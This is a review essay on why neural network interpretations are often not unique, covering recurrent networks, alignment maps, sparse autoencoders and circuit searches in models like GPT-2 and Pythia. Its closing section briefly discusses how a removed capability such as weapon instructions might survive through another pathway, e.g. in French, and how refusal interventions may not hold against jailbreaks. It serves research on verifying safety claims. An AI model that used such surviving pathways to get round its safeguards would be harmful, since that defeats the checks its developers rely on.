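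The preference comes from the training objective and the starting point, and a different objective would lead to a different preference. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised activity more heavily than weights, the best networks had high rank and resembled chains with feedback. Those networks were the most sensitive to noise, so requiring robustness ruled out the most extreme of them.

Width may also help by making training more reliable, as it did in Şimşek and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that wide networks may average out the randomness of their starting weights. Neither explanation requires wide networks to have fewer possible solutions.

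### Finding the solutions that training misses

Ordinary training samples only a small part of the possible solutions, so repeating it from new random weights may make a solution seem unique when it isn't. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) developed a way to push training toward other solutions. They train one network normally, then train more networks on the same task, penalizing each for activity similar to that of any earlier network.

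Both networks must produce the same output, so Qian and Pehlevan first remove the part of the activity that directly drives it. They then penalise the new network according to how well a linear formula predicts the *old* network's remaining activity from the *new* network's. If they penalised prediction in the opposite direction, the new network could lower the penalty by copying the old solution in a few units and filling the others with irrelevant activity. The old network would then predict little of the new one's activity, even though both used the same mechanism.

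They applied the method to three tasks and compared the results for each task with 40 normally trained networks, covering ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights.

| Task | Usual solution | Solution found with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add up one of two noisy signals, as a cue directs | Activity moves along a line of nearly stationary states, one line for each cue | Activity oscillates, and the shape of its path reflects the cue |
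| Remember the last pulse on each of three channels | Eight stable states, arranged like the corners of a cube | Oscillations, with no stable state for any of the eight memories |
| Remember an angle through a delay | A ring of stationary states, with a fixed code for the angle | Activity rotates, and the code for the angle rotates with it |

On the first task, all 40 ordinary networks found the usual solution. Differences in the scale of their initial weights produced distinguishable clusters, but the penalised networks were much farther from all the clusters than the clusters were from one another. Two networks can therefore have measurably different dynamics while using recognisably the same mechanism. In measurements such as those of Huang and colleagues, a fall in average distance with width may partly reflect less variation within one mechanism.

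The alternative networks usually did somewhat worse than the ordinary ones under training conditions, and their outputs on the three-channel task had visible imperfections. They sometimes did better in unusual conditions. One penalised network was clearly more accurate than the ordinary ones at remembering angles when the noise was high and the delay long, but less accurate when the delay was short. These differences support the view that the alternative networks use different mechanisms, rather than disguised versions of the usual one. They also mean that the networks are only approximately functionally equivalent.

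Qian and Pehlevan acknowledge that linear prediction is an imperfect guide to whether two networks work alike, and they tested only a few penalised networks on each task. They also did not test how width affects the search. Repeating the search on networks of increasing size would show whether greater capacity makes alternatives easier to find, even when ordinary training keeps producing the same solution.

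### A shared core in unrelated weights

Networks can also have completely different weights and still share a small part of their activity that performs the task. Schiffman calls this part an algorithmic core, a low-dimensional set of directions that is necessary and sufficient for the task. His method looks for directions along which activations vary widely and small changes strongly affect the output. It then checks that performance holds when only those directions are kept and collapses when they are removed.

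In his simplest experiment, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences drawn from four symbols, where the chance of each symbol depended only on the one before it. Compared position by position, the trained weights were nearly unrelated (cosine similarity near zero), but unless the units are matched first, reordering them could produce much of this difference. In each network, a three-dimensional core within the 64-dimensional activations was enough to preserve accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The cores were almost perpendicular to each other, but after a linear change of coordinates their activations correlated at about 0.99.

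Schiffman then fitted a linear rule to how each core's state changed from one symbol to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how quickly patterns fade or oscillate, closely matched those of the process that generated the sequences. He takes this as a sign that the networks learned a shared internal model of the process.

Much of this agreement follows from the task, however. The best prediction depends only on the latest symbol, so a core only needs to record which of the four symbols it was. If it uses four points that form a tetrahedron, a linear map plus a shift can turn them into any other tetrahedron, so a near-perfect correlation is almost automatic. A rule fitted to successive points would also recover the eigenvalues of the generating process, since the order of the symbols in the data already contains them. The experiment shows that the three networks hold the same information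 in a compact form, but it is weaker evidence that they compute their predictions in the same way.

Modular addition is a harder test of whether separately trained networks learn the same mechanism. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, and all three developed cores that represent addition as rotation, but the number and frequencies of the rotations differed. A general description of the mechanism as rotation therefore applies to all three networks, while one that lists the frequencies applies to only one. The same issue arises in the debate over the clock and pizza algorithms.

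When Schiffman continued training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task barely changed, but many more had to be removed to destroy performance.

This happens because spreading a computation over many parts can reduce the sum of squared weights. If a total strength of 1 is enough to give a clear answer, a single rotation can supply it with a squared strength of 1. Twenty-six equally useful rotations, each with strength 1/26, supply the same total, but their squares add up to only 1/26. The real rotations are not all equally useful, so the arrangement with the smallest sum of squares gives more strength to the more useful ones, but it still includes all of them.

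Greater width might make separately trained networks more alike while giving each one more valid circuits. Networks that each use a few of the 26 rotations can differ in which ones they use, but this difference disappears if they all use all 26. A network with all 26 also contains many smaller sets that might pass as complete circuits. If any five rotations were enough, there would be 65,780 such sets. Schiffman's analysis assumes that the rotations occupy nearly separate directions in the weights, and finds that overlap reduces the benefit of spreading across rotations. A wider network has more room for separate directions, so it might use more of the rotations. This remains a conjecture because Schiffman varied training time and weight decay in this experiment, not width.

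### When training produces competing algorithms

Training does not always favour one solution so strongly, and even very small networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* describes 10,000 training runs of a recurrent network with two units and four weights, whose activity had to move from one point to another in a fixed time. In some of the trained networks, the activity settled near the target. In others it circled past the target repeatedly, or passed through it once and then faded to zero.

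The sorting transformers of Gatmiry and colleagues are a clearer case of competing algorithms, because some relied on one attention layer and others on both. With numbers from 1 to 128 and equal scales of initial weights in the two layers, 26 of 100 training runs produced a network that needed the second layer. Every run used the same training data in the same order, so the random starting weights alone determined the outcome. Networks from two runs chosen at random would have differed in whether they needed the second layer about 38% of the time.

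A slight change to the starting weights removed the disagreement. When the scale of the second layer's initial weights was raised from 0.010 to 0.013, all 100 runs used both layers. When the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012 instead, none did. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights develops useful structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second.

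Nearly all networks relied on one layer when the numbers ran from 1 to 64, but most used both on the harder task, where they ran from 1 to 512. Greater width (more entries in the vector for each number) had the opposite effect and favoured the one-layer solution, possibly because wide networks can tell neighbouring numbers apart with smaller weights. With numbers up to 256, all runs agreed with one another at width 32 and again at width 80, but the two solutions were about equally common at a width of roughly 60. Extra width therefore increased variation across networks at first and later eliminated it, whereas the recurrent networks became steadily more alike as width increased.

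The same pattern complicates the contravariance principle. As the sorting task got harder, the networks at first went from nearly all learning one algorithm to being split between two, because the added difficulty made the second algorithm more likely to be learned before it made the first one rare.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer networks from 50 starting points. When all the layers started with weights of the same scale, some networks needed two attention layers, some three and some all four. When the later layers started with smaller weights, 14 of the 50 needed only the first. The number of types depends partly on the definition, because classifying networks by how many layers they need allows at most four types in a four-layer network and two in a two-layer one. Gatmiry and colleagues did not work out how the three- and four-layer solutions operate, so these may not be four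 different algorithms. The networks fell into only two groups by behaviour, since all those that used more than one layer could sort longer lists and those that used one could not.

Adding a second attention head to each layer removed even that difference. Some of these networks still used one layer and others two, but all of them sorted longer lists correctly, so testing list length could no longer distinguish the two kinds of solution.

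## How the flexibility of the interpretation method adds explanations

A network can seem to have more explanations because a researcher searches it with a more flexible method. In the three-unit XOR network, the two-case algorithm passed interchange tests only when the experimenter could swap combinations of units as well as whole units. The weights were the same either way, so the extra explanation came from allowing more kinds of swaps.

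Two common tools raise this problem. Alignment maps match a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoders express a layer's activations as sums of learned features, without needing a proposed algorithm.

### From single neurons to nonlinear maps

An alignment map φ reversibly converts a layer's activations h into an equally long list of new coordinates, φ(h). The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. To test a variable, the researcher runs an interchange intervention on its coordinates, then converts the result back into activations so that the network can finish its calculation.

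Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compared three kinds of map.

| Map | New coordinates | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The activations of single neurons | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Linear | The activations after a rotation or reflection | Each variable has its own directions |
| Nonlinear | The output of a second, reversible network | A variable may be stored in any form |

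With the identity map, the researcher only has to choose neurons. The other two maps need training, in which gradient descent adjusts φ until the outputs after each swap match the algorithm's predictions. Training therefore searches for a map that makes the proposal succeed, and a more flexible family of maps is more likely to contain one.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, a network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that solves its task. The proof has five assumptions:

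1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

To see how such a map works, suppose a network resembles the hand-built two-case network. Its two hidden activations are 0 and 0 for the input (0, 0), 0.1 and 0.1 for (1, 1), 1 and 0 for (1, 0), and 0 and 1 for (0, 1). The network returns 1 if the sum of these activations exceeds 0.5. Someone claims that it runs the not-both algorithm and stores the value of A OR B.

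The map can support this claim by giving each input two coordinates, the value of A OR B and a label that identifies the input. Swapping in a value that the base input already has changes nothing. The other swaps produce four new combinations of value and label, and the map can send each one to any unused activations that give the required output.

| Base input | Value of A OR B swapped in | Output the algorithm predicts | Activations the map supplies |
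|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

All sixteen base-source pairs now match the prediction, but only because the map contains the answer to every swap. For the same reason, Sutter and colleagues describe their general proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

The original two-case network violates the second assumption because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical hidden activations, so no map can make the not-both algorithm work there. We can rarely rule out an algorithm this way in a language model. Sutter and colleagues proved that untrained transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding, and they cite evidence that the assumption roughly holds in practice.

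### What trained maps can do

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues first tested this on a small network that took four vectors and computed whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. One proposed algorithm computes the two comparisons separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, its interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer encodes the algorithm's variables. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even in untrained networks.

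Trained maps of realistic size do not fit every algorithm. Another proposed algorithm stores a copy of the first vector, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the information was present and attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their maps.

The next experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task with John and Mary. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm uses this to determine which name should come next. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for untrained models.

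An untrained model does not solve the task, so it violates the theorem's fifth assumption. The map must have supplied the missing ability. The untrained model's activations still contain information about the order of the names, and a powerful map can extract this information and use it to supply activations that produce the right answer.

In the largest model, a nonlinear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy later in training, and linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. The complexity of the map needed for a good fit therefore fell as the model learned, which is more informative than the fact that a good fit existed.

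In another experiment, interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the fitted maps' training data, because the maps had learned something specific to the names they were trained on.

### Which maps should count

One response is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the theorem's construction. Sutter and colleagues say that their results might lead one to favor this restriction, but that they cannot justify it formally. Other researchers have found concepts that networks seem to store nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss. The interchange accuracy of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

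An older debate concerned probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can itself learn to compute the variable. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter and colleagues think similar measures could help with alignment maps, but they note that researchers never agreed on how to choose the right complexity for a probe.

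Testing on unfamiliar inputs is a more practical safeguard, since it doesn't require a theory of how networks store information. It rules out maps that memorise the answers to particular swaps, but not maps that have learned the task in a general way, so a researcher should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and see how much of the accuracy remains.

In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas suggests constraining the network instead of the interpretation method. He argues that training should include constraints that make internal features less arbitrary, because these features can become unrecognizable while the outputs stay the same, as in Braun and colleagues' elephant networks. He doesn't say which constraints would work.

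### How sparse autoencoders describe activations

Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes the activations x of one layer and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size.

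A sparse autoencoder is itself a network with one hidden layer, usually a very wide one. Training it can therefore produce different solutions even when the network under study stays the same.

### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features, saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights.

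To compare the two runs, Paulo and Belrose paired their features one to one to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The two runs shared only 42% of their features. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

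One of the unmatched features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, so the unmatched features were not all noise. The feature it was paired with in the other run was almost unrelated to it, so a researcher who trained only the second autoencoder could have missed it.

On the same model, the shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew and when more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the shared fraction was 30%. However, both the model and the dictionary were larger than in the Pythia experiment, so the lower figure does not show that larger networks have less consistent features.

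The type of autoencoder also affects how much training runs agree. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and set the others to zero. Training a ReLU autoencoder instead usually penalizes the sum of its feature activations. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders agreed more between runs than TopK autoencoders, even when their activations were equally sparse. They also cite Marks and colleagues, who trained two TopK autoencoders together and improved them by forcing their features to align.

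If training requires two runs to match, their agreement is not independent evidence that the features are real. Sharing a random seed can also make runs agree artificially. One study found closely matching features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in the collection it used had started from the same seed, which may explain much of the match.

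### What larger dictionaries add

A broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, earlier researchers found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time, and checked whether the smaller one's reconstruction of the layer's activations improved. Features that improved it carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while those that made it worse usually repeated information it already had.

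Both cases were common. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary reconstructed activations noticeably worse when this feature was active, so it lacked some of the information the feature captured, rather than representing it all with broader features.

Larger dictionaries also combined features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active each time, one for the colour and one for the shape. With nine features, one for each combination, only a single feature must be active. The sparsity requirement therefore favours a "blue square" feature once the dictionary is large enough, even if the network represents blue and square separately.

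Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each original feature. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. These breakdowns captured only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Still, a language model could use them to pick the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

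These results suggest that a new feature is not always a new mechanism. Exactly the same calculation in a network might be described with one "Einstein" feature from a large dictionary or three broader features from a small one. Using the smallest dictionary would avoid such duplication but leave out real information. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

### Redundant features and dictionary size

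Dictionaries can also contain several features that point in nearly the same direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists weak pressure towards sparsity, unbalanced training data and poor optimisation as possible causes of this duplication.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders and counted two features as redundant if the similarity of their decoder directions exceeded 0.7. Redundancy was typically concentrated in the quarter of features with the largest average share of the total activation on an input. These features had a median of 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

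For ReLU autoencoders trained on a small language model of children's stories, they report these percentages of dominant features with at least one redundant partner:

| Dictionary size | Dominant features with a redundant partner |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 21.2% |
| About 16,000 | 16.7% |
| About 65,000 | 28.6% |

The largest dictionary had the most redundancy, but redundancy did not rise steadily with dictionary size. The figures also come from a list of the ten most redundant configurations, so they do not show how redundancy normally changes with size.

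*Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested dictionaries of three sizes on Pythia-160M. In one comparison with about 32 active features per input, the ReLU autoencoder had an average of 247 duplicated features, about 8% of its dictionary, while the TopK autoencoder had 15. Yet the ReLU autoencoder was more consistent between seeds, scoring 0.90 and 0.82 on two measures, compared with 0.84 and 0.78 for TopK. Reducing redundancy within a dictionary therefore may not reduce disagreement between dictionaries.

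The penalties may explain part of the difference in duplication. If a feature with activation 10 splits into two copies with activations 4 and 6, the sum is still 10, so a penalty on the sum does not discourage the split. In a TopK autoencoder, the same split uses two of the limited number of active features instead of one.

Two features with similar decoder directions can still be active in different contexts. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that responded to "the" and another that responded to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations changed the output in a similar way. Whether the two features count as redundant therefore depends on whether researchers compare their effects on the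 output or the contexts in which they are active.

### Separating the tool from the network

A researcher can test whether extra explanations come from the interpretation method by varying the method's capacity while holding the network fixed. Any change in the number of explanations must then come from the method. Varying the network's capacity while holding the method's capacity fixed shows how the network affects the number.

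Most of these studies did the first experiment. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that the tool made little difference. It compares how script, wording, language and meaning affect the features of Gemma-3-27B, and a dictionary 16 times as large gave nearly identical results. A conclusion about broad patterns can therefore hold across dictionaries even if the individual features differ.

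| Study | Network | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter and colleagues | Fixed | Linear maps to eight-layer nonlinear maps | More complex maps fitted better, especially early in training |
| Paulo and Belrose | Fixed | Smaller to larger dictionaries | Larger dictionaries shared fewer features between runs |
| Leask and colleagues | Fixed | 768 to 98,304 features | Features split, combined and appeared for the first time |
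| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | Fixed | About 16,000 to 262,000 features | Broad findings barely changed |
| Sutter and colleagues | 31 million to 410 million parameters | Nonlinear maps | Perfect fit at every size before training |

The last row is an example of the reverse experiment, but the maps were so flexible that network size could not make a difference before training. After training, the two smallest models fitted less well than the larger ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations become harder for the map to use late in training.

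Paulo and Belrose also compared different models, but they scaled the dictionary with the layer's width. Larger dictionaries reduce agreement even when the model stays the same, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the network. Zhang and Wang came closer to isolating it by training autoencoders of three sizes on each of three language models. But the models differed in architecture and training data as well as capacity, and two of them, GPT-2 Small and OPT-125M, were almost the same size.

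Holding the tool's capacity constant is hard because the tool becomes more flexible as the network widens, even if the researcher allows only linear maps. A linear map for a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 degrees of freedom, and one for a layer of 1,024 neurons has 523,776. The exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues had the same problem, because its rules were fixed but the number of candidate circuits grew with the network.

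Dictionaries present a similar choice. If a layer doubles in width, the researcher can keep the number of dictionary features fixed or double it, and neither option clearly keeps the tool the same. A convincing study would do both, and would also apply each tool to untrained networks of every size, where any increase in the number of explanations could not come from learned mechanisms.

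## What an explanation can claim when it is not unique

A researcher who keeps the tool fixed and checks it on untrained networks may still find several explanations of one behaviour. Only some statements about the network are then safe to make.

### Four claims about two circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, here called P and Q, each copy X, and the output is P OR Q. The output always equals X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it.

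| Claim | About P alone | About P and Q together |
|---|---|---|
| This circuit suffices | True | True |
| This circuit is necessary | False | True |
| This is how the model does it | False | True |
| Nothing else in the model does it | False | True |

An experimenter tests whether P suffices by setting Q to 0. The output then equals P, which equals X, so P suffices. Setting P to 0 tests whether P is necessary. Q still supplies the right output, so P is not necessary.

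Both conclusions depend on using 0 as the replacement value. If the experimenter holds Q at 1 instead, the output is always 1, so P no longer suffices. If the experimenter holds P at 1, the output is wrong whenever X is 0, so P now looks necessary. Claims of sufficiency and necessity therefore have no definite meaning until the experimenter specifies what replaces the missing part.

Forcing Q to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1 whenever X is 0. The claim that P is how the model computes its output is therefore wrong, because it implies that Q plays no role. Only the account that includes both units predicts the effect of forcing either one. That account is also complete, because the network has no other internal units. For a language model, a researcher can list the components but cannot check every combination of them.

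Each of the two low-overlap GPT-2 circuits is sufficient for the task by itself, but Chen and colleagues found that the model can no longer do the task when either one is removed. Each circuit therefore also looks necessary, probably because the two share a few essential edges.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that an average over many prompts does not show that a circuit is necessary on any particular prompt. Showing that requires knowing what the model would have done on the same prompt without the circuit, with everything else held fixed in a stated way. They treat uniqueness as a separate claim, which requires ruling out the alternatives.

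### What an explanation is for

On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, so several explanations can be good enough at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view. Joshi and colleagues attribute another version to Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability by its success on measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on biology, where mechanisms exist at many levels and no single level is the true one. Someone who wants to control a network's outputs may therefore need to divide it into different parts than someone who wants to detect deception.

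Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about what an explanation can claim. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the network. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed prediction and control. Both groups could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

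Differences in purpose or level do not account for all the conflicts. Méloux and colleagues held both fixed in their logic-gate networks and still found thousands of incompatible explanations. Joshi and colleagues also object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass that task and fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone rephrases the question. Anyone who wants to predict behavior on untested inputs has to care which explanation is right.

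Realists hold that a network runs one algorithm, and that criteria which leave several candidates are too weak. Méloux and colleagues find this assumption throughout the field, though researchers more often take it for granted than argue for it. Perhaps the best argument for it is in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, where Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, because nobody can test every input. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this mistake, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

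The CLIP case is better evidence that searching for mechanisms is worthwhile than that the mechanisms found are unique. The discovery was useful whether or not other mechanisms in CLIP could produce the same mistake. Kästner and Crook argue for an account of the whole system, which need not be the only possible one.

Realism also faces a problem that philosophers of science call contrastive underdetermination, in which we cannot tell from the evidence which of several rival theories is right. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. If two explanations of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment could distinguish them.

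Further experiments can rule out many rival circuits. "P alone" and "Q alone" agree on normal inputs, but forcing Q to 1 shows that "P alone" is incomplete, and forcing P to 1 shows the same of "Q alone". An experimenter can force any activation in a network to any value, which is rarely possible in a brain or an economy, so much of the underdetermination may remain only because nobody has run the right experiments. The two readings of the three-unit XOR network are closer to the case from physics, because both pass every interchange test if the experimenter may swap combinations of units. Méloux and colleagues also warn that some questions about networks are so computationally hard that researchers may never settle them in practice.

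A third response is to report either what the valid explanations have in common or the whole set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes this approach and treats each circuit found by a search as a sample from a class of interchangeable circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends reporting the class whenever the evidence fits more than one member. Chen and colleagues also describe each circuit as one of many valid realisations, but they doubt that the circuits have an essential core.

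The explanations may have very little in common. In the P and Q network, P alone, Q alone, and the two together each reproduce the output. No unit belongs to all three circuits, so a report limited to shared units would be empty. All three do use the same algorithm, which is to copy the input. Anyone reporting what explanations share must therefore specify whether they mean a set of parts, a direction in the activations, or an algorithm, as the work on shared cores also showed.

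How much uniqueness a researcher needs may depend on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour may require identifying only a group of related concepts, while editing a single fact requires separating the individual elements. Adjusting the requirement to the task seems more workable than demanding one mechanism for every purpose, but they do not settle which tasks need only the weaker kinds of identification.

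### Testing the tie-breakers

Researchers can rule out some competing explanations by restricting which ones they allow or by running new interventions on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restrictions when many predictive models fit the same data, and new interventions when a network contains several sufficient pathways. Restricting explanations in the second case can hide one of the pathways.

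One rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest components. This rules out circuits with connections that do nothing, which probably account for many of the explanations in the logic-gate networks. In the P and Q network, though, it favors P alone or Q alone over the pair, even though only the pair predicts every intervention. It also gives no reason to prefer P or Q, because exchanging them leaves the network unchanged. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity did not narrow the candidates to one.

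Preferring the simplest algorithm rules out needlessly elaborate explanations, but which algorithm is simplest depends on which operations count as basic. With AND, OR and NOT, the not-both algorithm for XOR uses four operations and the two-case algorithm uses five. If "A without B" counts as one operation, both use three. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends simplicity as one virtue of explanations, but says that how to measure it for interpretability is still an open question. Even an agreed measure could mislead, because the hand-built two-case network runs the two-case algorithm even if another algorithm for XOR is simpler.

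Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. An explanation would have to cover all the network's internal states, and researchers would have to justify any omission by the causal effects of what they left out. This requirement rules out P alone and Q alone, since each ignores a unit that can change the output. It does not settle the dispute over the three-unit XOR network, where both readings already use every unit. It also helps little if researchers allow unrestricted alignment maps. In a large network, a pathway may matter only in certain contexts, and researchers would not know in advance which interventions would reveal it. An explanation that accounted for everything might also be as complicated as the network.

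Checking whether methods agree can expose conclusions that depend on one arbitrary setting. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 Small for circuits for the task with John and Mary, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Fixed code turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the threshold, and two of these chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that many components were involved, mostly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that a few components in late layers were involved.

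Standardising the most influential setting, the measure of circuit quality, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. Comparing circuits of equal size lowered it to about 27%, so much of the original disagreement came from differences in size. All circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, but so did random sets of edges of those sizes, so the circuits' agreement is uninformative.

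Mahale also argues that the circuits do not share a mechanism, because they agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance predicts. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.015. However, a third of the circuits had only ten edges and were about 51% accurate, and circuits that are nearly guessing will disagree whatever mechanism the full model uses. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate, so their kappa depends on which few examples each got wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that accurate circuits compute in different ways, though it is good evidence that search settings affect published claims, at least on this one model and task.

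Agreement can also be an artefact of how researchers compare circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits from a network with all its weights available and another with 75% of them fixed at zero. The two networks seemed to share most of their top ten attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A rule that always takes the first of several tied heads will favour the same heads in both networks, whatever they compute. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to a random baseline.

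Testing whether a circuit transfers to new inputs rules out circuits that depend on quirks of the original prompts. The Pythia transfer tests showed that circuits with different edges could do the same job. But transfer cannot distinguish explanations that work equally well on every input, such as P alone and Q alone, which both always give the right output. Transfer tests can also miss small differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* estimates that its test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own word-frequency band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The study also did not test for specialisation among word positions or among features inside a component.

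None of these rules reliably narrows the candidates to one explanation. Further interventions are the most defensible as evidence about the network, because a preference for small or simple explanations can favour a wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if at least one candidate answers every question exactly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. More than one may still remain.

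### Presence, absence and removal

For safety work, the four claims require very different amounts of evidence. One working circuit can show that a capability is present, but showing that it is absent, or that developers have removed it completely, requires ruling out every circuit that could supply it. This asymmetry is inferred from Joshi and colleagues' distinction between finding a circuit and showing that it is the only one, though they do not state it in this form.

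Suppose developers want to remove a model's ability to give instructions for making a weapon. They find one pathway and delete it, and the model no longer gives the instructions in any English test. If a second pathway handles requests in French, the model still has the ability. The test results hold for the English inputs covered, but they don't justify the developers' claim that the ability is gone for all inputs.

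Joshi and colleagues give an example in which researchers replace activations in one layer and change how often the model refuses a request. The result supports the claim that intervening on that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

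When a model fails a task after a deletion, its remaining weights may still be able to do more than the failure suggests. Removing the three-edge core broke GPT-2's performance on the task with names, yet Chen and colleagues still found circuits without those edges for two easier versions of the task. This does not prove that the full ability survived, but it suggests that developers who claim to have removed a capability should search the damaged model for other circuits as well as test its behaviour.

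A claim that a network contains a mechanism also needs a control, because a sufficiently flexible search can supply an ability that the network lacks, as happened with the alignment maps on untrained language models. A circuit that works with everything else set to zero shows what the weights can do in that condition, which may differ from what the model does in use. This is a weaker claim, but it could still matter to someone worried that an attacker might modify the model.

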